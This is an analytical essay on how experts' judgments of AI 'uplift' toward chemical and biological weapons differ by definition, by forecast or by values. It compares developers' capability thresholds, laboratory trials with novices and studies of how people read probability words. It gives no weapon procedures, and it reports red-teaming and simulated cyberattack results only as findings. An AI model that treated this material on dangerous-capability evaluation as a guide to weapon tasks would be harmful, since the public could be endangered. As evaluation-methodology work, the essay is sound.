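# Definitional and substantive disagreement in expert judgments of AI uplift

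## What separates a disagreement about words from a disagreement about AI uplift?

In AI safety, *uplift* is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it. The term comes up most often in discussions of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a model might let someone carry out a harmful task that was previously beyond their skill. Developers and governments therefore ask specialists whether a given model provides "meaningful uplift" to a "novice", roughly a person without specialist training in the task. The specialists often disagree, either because they expect different things to happen or because they expect the same thing but attach different meanings to "meaningful" or "novice". Anyone acting on the answers needs to know which kind of disagreement it is, because research can settle the first kind but only a better-worded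 question can settle the second.

### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

Every claim of uplift is a comparison with a *baseline*, the tools and help a person has without the AI model, such as internet search. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, induce the bacteria to make a harmless protein, and prepare the sample for testing. Five people had only the internet, which was the baseline, and the other five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group finished all three days of work, compared with three in the group with the model. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four.

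The groups were far too small for statistical conclusions, and the researchers helped participants who got stuck. But even if the figures were exactly right, they would not yield a single measure of uplift. The completion rate with the model was three times as high on first attempts (60% against 20%) but only a third higher over two attempts (80% against 60%), so someone has to decide which count matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues call uplift "not well defined" and argue that it becomes clearer once researchers state a threat model, which describes the attacker and the attacker's motives and available resources.

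Experts can also calculate uplift in different ways. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring harmful uplift as a ratio, with the user's unaided performance as the denominator. If a novice had no chance of success without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. A ratio makes different tasks easier to compare, but it gives the same value, 2, to a rise from 5% to 10% and to a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Two experts could easily disagree about the size of an uplift if one thinks in ratios and the other in extra successes.

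Such choices matter because developers tie safeguards to them. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, most of the determination depended on red-teaming, in which expert and non-expert testers probe what the model can do.

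A decision like this probably has to rest on judgment. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-in tasks, and someone must then judge how far success on those tasks indicates success at making a weapon. Laboratory trials can also take months to plan and run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI systems change faster than the usual timescale of experiments, so the system being tested may be out of date before the trial ends.

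*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting judgments, usually numerical ones, from specialists. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe it as a way to summarize limited knowledge when policymakers have to act before conclusive evidence arrives. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to uplift from language models. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. This records uncertainty about a quantity carefully, but it does not help much if the experts have different quantities in mind.

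### Three kinds of disagreement

Suppose experts A and B both expect 5 out of every 100 novices to complete a dangerous procedure with internet search alone, and 10 out of 100 to complete it with a new model. An interviewer asks whether the model gives novices meaningful uplift. A says yes, because A considers a doubling meaningful. B says no, because B calls uplift meaningful only if at least half of the novices succeed. Both would still predict the same results for a trial. They have a *definitional disagreement*, which is a difference between answers that disappears when the experts interpret the question the same way.

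In a second case, A and B both take "meaningful" to mean that the success rate at least doubles, and both put the baseline at 5%. A expects the rate with the model to be 10% and B expects 6%, so A again says yes and B again says no. This is a *substantive disagreement*, a difference in what experts expect to happen that remains when they read the words the same way. A trial could in principle show whose forecast was closer.

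People who expect the same outcomes can also disagree about how much uplift or harm should count, which is *evaluative disagreement*. A and B might both forecast 10%, agree that the rate doubles, and still differ on whether five extra successes per hundred attempts justify restricting the model. Perhaps B cares more about the medical research that a restriction would slow down. Knol and colleagues treat "value diversity" among analysts as a dimension of uncertainty separate from gaps in knowledge. Their example is experts assigning severity weights to diseases, where more data on the diseases would not settle how bad it is to have one.

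To tell the first two cases apart, the interviewer writes out A's reading and puts that version to both experts, then does the same with B's reading. For the two forecasts above, with a baseline of 5% throughout, the answers are as follows.

| Expected success rate with the model | Reading: "the rate at least doubles" | Reading: "at least half succeed" |
|---|---|---|
| A expects 10%, B expects 10% | Both say yes | Both say no |
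| A expects 10%, B expects 6% | A says yes, B says no | Both say no |

In the bottom right cell, A and B expect different rates, but both rates are so far below half that their yes-or-no answers match. An interviewer who tried only that reading would wrongly conclude that the experts had no substantive disagreement. Asking for the expected rate as well as a yes or no removes the problem.

Real disagreements are often about both words and uplift. If A takes "meaningful" to mean a doubling and expects 10%, while B takes it to mean a 50% success rate and expects 6%, they differ in both their definitions and their forecasts. Later statistical work tries to measure the two differences separately.

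Evaluative disagreement is harder to separate out, because "meaningful" is partly a value word. If told to use A's reading, B might reply, "Fine, the rate doubles, so yes, but nobody should restrict a model over that." This removes the definitional disagreement but leaves an evaluative one, which may have been there all along and may even be why B set the threshold at one half. This is probably common, since few people decide what "meaningful" means without considering what will follow from the answer.

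### Barring the contested word

The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once the people arguing distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

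Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that. He considers a simpler test in which each party defines the expression and the two then check whether they agree about the sentence under each definition. He calls this a useful heuristic but notes that many expressions have no clear definition. This matters for uplift because an expert may be quite sure whether a case is "meaningful uplift" without having a definition to offer.

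His alternative, the method of elimination, does not require anyone to produce one. It goes like this:

1. Bar the contested term.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, and where that disagreement is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, it is part of the original dispute if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead reasonable parties to agree on the old one, and agreeing that it is false would do the same.
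3. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If none exists, it was, apart from some special cases.

If the interviewer bars "meaningful uplift" and its near-synonyms ("material", "significant", "real help"), A and B in the first case have nothing left to dispute about what will happen, because they agree on how many novices succeed with and without the model. In the second case they can still state their disagreement, because A accepts and B rejects the claim that "at least 10 in 100 novices with the model will complete the procedure." If they turned out to understand "complete" differently, the interviewer could bar that word too and repeat the test.

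When two people offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. Here, uplift₁ could stand for a doubling of the success rate and uplift₂ for a success rate of at least one half. The experts then stop using "uplift" without a subscript and say whether they disagree about uplift₁, uplift₂, or neither.

The method has several weaknesses, and Chalmers acknowledges most of them. The most important for threshold decisions involves words like "ought". Two experts may agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the model ought to face restrictions. If an interviewer bars "ought", then "should", "acceptable" and "justified", the experts eventually have no words left to state their disagreement. Followed mechanically, the method would class it as verbal. Chalmers thinks that would be a mistake, because this is what he calls a bedrock dispute, one that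 no more basic terms can clarify. (His use of "substantive" is wider than the one defined earlier and includes moral disputes.) So an interviewer who bars words and finds no remaining difference in forecasts still has to ask separately what the experts think should follow.

In other cases, how a word is defined has practical consequences. Chalmers gives the examples of law and contracts, where a dispute about what counts as murder may be verbal in one sense and still seriously affect someone's life. Capability thresholds seem similar. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model provides "material uplift", experts can agree about every success rate and still disagree about whether the promise applies. Their argument matters because it is about what the developer committed to, or should have committed to, and it helps if they say so openly.

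People can also converge for the wrong reason. Chalmers notes that settling the meaning of a term might make the parties more cooperative, and that they might then agree on a matter of fact that had nothing to do with the term. On an expert panel, for example, members might defer to a senior colleague. If a difference disappears after the experts discuss definitions, that is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the difference was definitional.

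Some philosophers think that people are too quick to call a dispute merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal accuses careful people of arguing pointlessly, and that this accusation carries a heavy burden of proof. Forecasting panels have an advantage over philosophers here, because the organizers can put the reworded question to the same experts and see whether they still disagree.

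### Four sources of different readings

In *Risk, assumptions and uncertainty*, the conservation scientist Mark Burgman (2014) distinguishes linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the words, from uncertainty caused by natural variation or lack of knowledge. He lists four kinds of linguistic uncertainty, which he credits to a 2002 paper he wrote with Helen Regan and Mark Colyvan. The list comes from ecology but applies fairly well to AI safety, where "meaningful" causes much the same trouble as "endangered" does in ecology.

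*Vagueness* means that a word has borderline cases. Anyone would call a rise in the success rate from 5% to 90% meaningful, and almost nobody would say that of a rise from 5% to 5.1%. A rise from 5% to 10% is a borderline case, which competent speakers can call meaningful or not. Published thresholds have this problem too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one provider for relying on "material uplift" without specifying what counts as material.

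A word is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct meanings and the listener cannot tell which one the speaker intends. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, for example, safety researchers use "uplift" for a gain in what people can do, whereas OpenAI, which has rarely used the term, has meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. An expert using the second meaning could answer "very little uplift" about a model that helps novices enormously, because its predecessor helped them almost as much. The same paper finds that "baseline" can mean either how the participants performed before they got the model or how a separate control group performed without it.

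With *context dependence*, a word's meaning depends on the setting, and the speaker has not said which setting applies. A recent biology graduate is a novice compared with professional virologists but a specialist compared with the general public. If the question uses only the word "novice", one expert may imagine the graduate and another someone who has never held a pipette. They could then report very different success rates, and it would look as if they disagreed about the model.

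*Underspecificity* is unwanted generality. "Could the model help a novice produce a toxin?" doesn't specify how long the novice has, what equipment is available, how much toxin counts, or how many tries are allowed. At Los Alamos, the number of tries alone made the difference between a threefold increase and an increase of one third. Adding detail fixes underspecificity but not vagueness. An interviewer can state the equipment, the deadline and the number of tries, but "meaningful" remains just as vague until somebody sets a threshold for it.

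### Agreement in words only

So far the experts have given different answers, but they can also disagree while giving the same answer. Chalmers calls this mere verbal agreement, where two people accept the same sentence partly or wholly because they understand it differently.

In a variation on the example, A still expects the success rate to rise from 5% to 10% and counts a doubling as meaningful. B still requires a success rate of at least one half, but now expects the model to bring novices to 60%. Both say that the model provides meaningful uplift, so a summary would show consensus, although B expects six times as many successes as A does. If the interviewer defines meaningful uplift as a success rate of at least one half, A's answer changes to no and the disagreement becomes visible. Clarifying a question can therefore increase the number of experts who visibly disagree, and such an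 increase is not evidence that the clarification failed.

A unanimous "no" can be more misleading than a split vote. Suppose expert A expects the model to raise novices' chance of success from 5% to 6%, and counts uplift as meaningful only if that chance at least doubles. Expert B expects a rise from 5% to 45%, but counts uplift as meaningful only if the chance reaches at least 50%. Both would answer "no". A developer that follows up only on split votes would never learn that B expects the model to make novices nine times as likely to succeed.

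## Which words in uplift questions can experts read differently?

The experts in these examples differed over one word, "meaningful". Real questions about uplift contain several such words. If "uplift", "novice", "success" and "serious harm" each had only two readings, the members of a panel could interpret a question containing all four in sixteen ways.

### The official wordings

Official definitions are of limited help because each developer has written its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for help with biological and chemical weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds.

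| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | Baseline in the wording | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | "Novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | "Known biological or chemical threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or nobody | Enough to develop the threat, or the model does all the work | None | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat made without people |
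| Anthropic, CB-1 (April 2026) | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" | None | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (April 2026) | "Threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Significantly help" | None | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (September 2025) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift" that adds expected harm | None | Harm "at severe scale" |

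Unlike OpenAI's High level, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm in the world as well as on what a user could do. The two companies' cybersecurity thresholds differ in the same way, and Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

Sometimes a developer has no threshold to interpret. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. According to Anterola and colleagues, that result triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had dropped its cybersecurity category two months earlier.

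The wordings also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. On 1 September OpenAI still used the framework's Critical level, judging that its model Astra had reached it for cybersecurity. The 2025 text describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as doing this "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human help fits the later description but not the original one. OpenAI may only have wanted plainer language, but an expert who had read only *Path to Astra* could reach a different verdict from one who had read the framework.

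### "Uplift"

Besides ratios and extra successes, experts may think in odds, which are successes divided by failures. If half of a group succeeds with internet search and three quarters succeed with a model, the success rate is 25 percentage points higher and 1.5 times as high, but the odds are three times as high. When more than half of people already succeed without a model, no model can double the success rate, so an expert who requires a doubling cannot find uplift, whatever the results.

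Experts may also be thinking of one person or of everybody who might try. Anterola and colleagues model the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They subtract the figure without AI from the figure with AI, then add up the results for different kinds of attack. A model can raise any of the three terms. Say that 100 people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success. If a model leaves that chance at 1% but encourages another 100 people to try, the expected number of successes rises from one a year to two. Each attacker is no more capable than before, yet the danger has doubled.

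Even for individuals, the average may be the wrong measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* contrasts average improvements for typical users with worst-case uplift for determined attackers. If a model makes one person in 100 competent and doesn't help the rest, the average barely changes, but that one person may be enough to carry out an attack.

Experts can also read "baseline" differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The comparison group could use search engines, videos and online forums, but could not post questions, contact anyone for help or use AI tools. The baseline for OpenAI's High level is instead unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

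If a new model is exactly as helpful as one that anyone can already download, its uplift might be large compared with the tools of 2021, but it is zero compared with what people can use today. Using the 2021 baseline prevents a model from looking harmless just because earlier models already offered similar help, while using today's baseline shows what restricting this particular model would achieve.

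"With the model" also needs explaining. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. An expert judging a public product would have to account for such filters and for who has access. Anterola and colleagues adjust their harm estimates for how the developer releases a model. The amount of computing also matters. In one automated biology test of Claude Mythos 5.1, the outside reviewers of Anthropic's determination estimated that human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The result may therefore understate what the model could do with a bigger budget.

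Users might also come to a model with no plan, or with one they want to improve. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measured uplift in both cases. For "generative" uplift, some non-experts wrote attack plans with a model from the start. For "revisionist" uplift, others wrote plans using only a search engine, then revised them with the model on a second day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the revisionist gain could come from the extra day.

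### "Meaningful", "significant" and "material"

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In a population of a million novices, 0.01% is 100 people.

Anthropic has raised similar doubts about its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote the report it published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, in which Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. On CB-2, Anthropic wrote that the wording, taken "at face value", would mean that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons. It still judged that Opus 4.7 did not pass, because this literal reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic could therefore have answered yes or no from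 the same test results, depending on how it read "significantly help".

The later determination for Mythos 5.1 has the same problem. The outside review describes CB-2 in one place as replacing extremely specialized expertise, and in another as substituting for expert researchers or "meaningfully" accelerating them. A model that makes experts faster but replaces none of them fits only the second description. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. Their main worry was that so much depended on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in total, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With three raters, one person's unusual reading of a word can change a third of the answers. The reviewers also wanted independent assessors to see the non-public evidence, which would help catch such differences.

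"Significant" is especially ambiguous because it also has a technical meaning. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing its core tasks. An expert who counted only statistically significant results as significant help would miss such a doubling almost two times out of three. The same expert would count even a trivial gain if the trial were large enough.

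Gupta and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by requiring "material" uplift to be statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude, although experts can still read "meaningful" differently. Their findings also depended on the measure. By one metric, models gave expert-level instruction in all four domains studied (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Experts who equate uplift with good instruction would have given a more worrying answer than experts who ask whether the plans improved.

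Some readings of "meaningful" require a much larger effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends designing trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold improvement as an example. An expert who took "meaningful" to mean at least a fivefold improvement would not count a threefold one.

### "Novice"

Researchers define "novice" quite differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, counted people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments as novices.

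An English graduate who has never studied science could have joined Hong's trial or Zhang's study, but she has too little training for Gupta's biology group and probably for OpenAI's "basic relevant technical background". A biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory is too qualified for Gupta's group, but he fits Hong's rule and CB-1, for which Anthropic mentions undergraduate science degrees.

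Skill with AI is separate from skill in biology. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so they may not have been novices at getting answers from a chatbot, even though they were novices in biology. Hong and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by giving everyone four hours of training in using language models.

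Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" is different again because it refers to resources, which do not always match skill. Anterola and colleagues take the phrase to imply roughly the same expertise as the other companies' lower thresholds. Read literally, though, it would include a virologist with no money and exclude a very rich beginner.

### "Success"

"Success" can mean that a novice answered a question correctly, wrote a plausible plan, or did the work. Zhang and colleagues scored answers and computer-based tasks, Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade written plans, and Hong and colleagues tested what people produced in the laboratory. Success in the laboratory also depended on where Hong and colleagues set the pass mark. They lowered it for one task after the trial had finished, but before they knew which group each participant was in.

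The biggest difference is between completing one step and completing the whole chain. Gupta and colleagues asked specialists to estimate the probability of success for each part of a plan and then for the plan as a whole. Anterola and colleagues show that if every stage is necessary, the overall probability is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded.

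An expert asked how much a model improves "success" might reasonably report the gain at one stage of a task or the gain for the whole task. In a hypothetical task with five necessary stages and a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of finishing is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at one stage from 30% to 90%, the chance of finishing rises to about 0.73%. Both chances triple, but the gain is 60 percentage points at that stage and only about half a percentage point for the whole task.

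This is why Anterola and colleagues think that even very large help with information might barely change the overall probability while the physical stages remain difficult. But they add that an attacker can complete some stages by several routes, so judging those stages by one route alone underestimates the attacker's chances. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

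A threshold quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concerns uplift that lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. One expert may take "reliably" to mean that the same person could succeed repeatedly, and another that most people who tried would succeed once. A third might think the question should omit the word, because a single success with a weapon that kills many people would be a disaster.

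### "Serious harm"

In OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high threshold to give the worst risks the most attention. Two state laws on AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a much lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues summarize both laws as covering risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Gupta and colleagues limited their study to scenarios with at least 100 casualties.

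An attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet the laws' numerical test but not Gupta's, and one that killed 500 would meet both but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's "catastrophic damages" and Google DeepMind's "severe scale" contain no number, so experts could disagree about whether either attack qualifies.

Small changes in wording also affect which events count as serious harm. In their discussion of biological risk, Anterola and colleagues shorten SB 53's test to more than 50 deaths, leaving out serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 100 would meet the full test but not the shortened one. Anterola and colleagues also note that SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would not reach its $1 billion threshold. An expert who thinks in yearly totals would call that $2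 billion loss serious harm.

### The same evidence, different verdicts

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much these readings matter. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The preregistered main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

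Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Specialists had forecast much higher completion rates. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with models helping a lot or hindering people.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The same analysis gave an estimate of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, so the per-task figure should not be multiplied across them, which would give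 2.9.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology problems, using models of roughly the same generation. They describe novices with language models as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. But 4.16 times 5% is almost 21%, so these figures do not match if 4.16 is a plain ratio. The interval they give, from 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. If 4.16 is also an odds ratio, accuracy would rise from 5% to about 18%, which is consistent with the reported result. On that reading, the success rate was about three and a half times as high with the models, which is still a large difference.

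The next table applies several readings of "meaningful uplift" to both studies.

| Reading | Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Zhang and colleagues, computer |
|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant gain on the main measure | No | Yes |
| Probably some benefit | Yes, on a typical task | Yes |
| A gain of at least 10 percentage points | No for the core tasks together, yes for cell culture alone (69% against 55%) | Yes, about 12 points |
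| Success at least doubles | Not on the best estimate of 1.42, though the interval allows it | Yes |
| Success is at least five times as high | No | Not on the best estimate |
| At least half of novices succeed | No for the core tasks together | No, on average |
| Novices match experts | Not tested | Yes, on three of four tests |

Two careful experts could agree on every number in the laboratory trial and still give different answers, one "yes, probably some" and the other "no". Neither answer is obviously better. Completing the core tasks is closer to what an attacker would need, but it happened too rarely to measure well. The per-task estimate uses more of the data, but it concerns separate skills and comes from an analysis chosen after the fact. Even the core tasks were far from a complete project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials.

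The comparison with experts also depends on the time and tools each group had. On these tests, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not language models, while novices had up to an hour and a half. Novices with models might still do well against experts with the same amount of time, but the study did not test that.

The advantage in Zhang and colleagues' study disappeared on one task, where participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%. Both groups had received the most important research paper for the problem, and the researchers suspect that this removed much of what a model could add. That would fit the view that the baseline matters as much as the model, but the evidence is weak because a missing instruction and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

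The two studies' results probably differ more because of how each study defined success than because of the models, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that models may help less in a laboratory than good results on written tests indicate. Both studies used models from 2025, so an expert asked about the models of late 2026 also has to judge how much models have changed.

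### Whether novices or experts matter more

If a question about uplift does not name a user, experts have to choose one, and they disagree about which choice is right. The argument for focusing on novices is mostly that there are so many of them. Few people have the training to make a dangerous pathogen, and Zhang and colleagues argue that language models enlarge the group that could try, in which they include careless people who mean no harm. On this view, a modest improvement for many people could be worse than a large improvement for a few, and trained people already know much of what a model could provide.

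Those who worry more about experts can reply that a novice often cannot use what a model offers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while trained people can check a suggestion and fit it into their work. They say this may be why trained researchers have gained more from AI in other studies. Their own participants, with or without language models, rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Experts may also be able to do far more damage, which is presumably why OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both mention them.

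Better models could weaken this reply. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. If a model can do most of a task by itself, it matters less that the user cannot judge its work. However, the study's tasks were done on a computer, so the result is little evidence about tasks that need practised manual skill.

The two sides would have to agree on the values in the formula for expected harm. Suppose that in one year 1,000 novices each attempt an attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Two expert teams also try, and the model raises each team's chance from 10% to 20%. The model then adds 0.4 expected successes among novices and 0.2 among experts. If all successful attacks are equally harmful, the model adds twice as much expected harm through novices as through experts. If an expert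 attack does ten times as much harm as a novice one, the model adds five times as much through experts.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues did not estimate the number of biological attacks or the harm from each, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. If the question named the user, experts would at least be answering about the same people. They could still disagree about how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each would do. Some would also give extra weight to the worst possible attack, even if both groups added the same expected harm.

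## How widely do readings of risk words vary?

Experts could read "meaningful" or "novice" differently, but that doesn't tell us how much their readings differ in practice. Researchers have measured such differences mainly for probability words, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The best-known case comes from US intelligence.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, a group of senior officials who prepared forecasts for the US government, wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording,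 what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

The Board member who answered 20% and the one who answered 80% may have disagreed about Soviet plans rather than about the meaning of the phrase, because each gave the odds of an attack that they had had in mind. Their answers therefore don't quite prove that people read the phrase differently. If they did disagree about Soviet plans, their disagreement was substantive, and they missed it because the phrase was vague enough for both to accept. The State Department's reading is better evidence of a difference over words, because those officials were interpreting someone else's sentence.

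Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" meant 75% (give or take about 12), and "probably not" meant 30% (give or take about 10). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to have the table printed in every estimate. Even Kent did not follow it exactly. In the table, "almost certainly not" can mean a chance of up to 12%, but elsewhere in the article he explains the phrase as 5% or less.

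In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark tested such phrases on 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, or answered that no number fitted. This part of the survey mentioned no events, so differences in forecasts could not affect the answers. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common answer, and 16 expressions met this standard. For "probably", 90% of the analysts were within 10 points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were within 10 points of the most common answer, 60%, and Wark puts the significant range of answers at 25% to 95%.

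"Unlikely" passed the test, but its consensus range of 10% to 30% still spans a threefold difference. When the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, a reader could reasonably have taken that to mean a 1 in 10 or a 3 in 10 chance that it had.

### Readers of climate and intelligence reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, officially defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the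 probability the report's writers had intended and the lowest and highest values the writers could have meant.

A quarter of the volunteers interpreted "very likely" as less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", more than three times the official maximum for "very unlikely". Nearly two thirds of these volunteers put at least some of the terms in the wrong order.

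The IPCC's overlapping definitions may be partly to blame. Under them, an event with a probability of 95% is both "very likely" and "likely". People outside Illinois also tend to read the words as closer to 50% than the writers intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found this tendency among lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. The size of the problem varies by country. *Lost in translation* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings than British readers' and varied more from person to person.

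US intelligence agencies now use a standard that gives each probability term its own range, with no overlap between ranges. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, who read eight statements from US intelligence reports. The standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely", and about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of answers lie within one standard deviation of the average.

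The larger spread for negative words is a problem for questions about uplift, which often concern rare events. Wintle and colleagues suggest that "likely" makes people think of reasons why an event would happen, while "unlikely" makes them think about it not happening, which is harder. People also have less practice at judging unlikely events, since they notice what happens more than what doesn't.

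There may not be enough words to distinguish between very rare events. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. If one expert thinks a novice's attack has a 1 in 200 chance of success and another thinks it has a 1 in a million chance, both could use that term correctly, although their forecasts differ by a factor of 5,000.

### Drawing a word's meaning as a curve

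Most probability words fit some probabilities better than others, which a single number per word does not show. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, described this with a *membership function*. For each probability, the function scores how well a word fits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely). They estimated the functions from people's pairwise comparisons.

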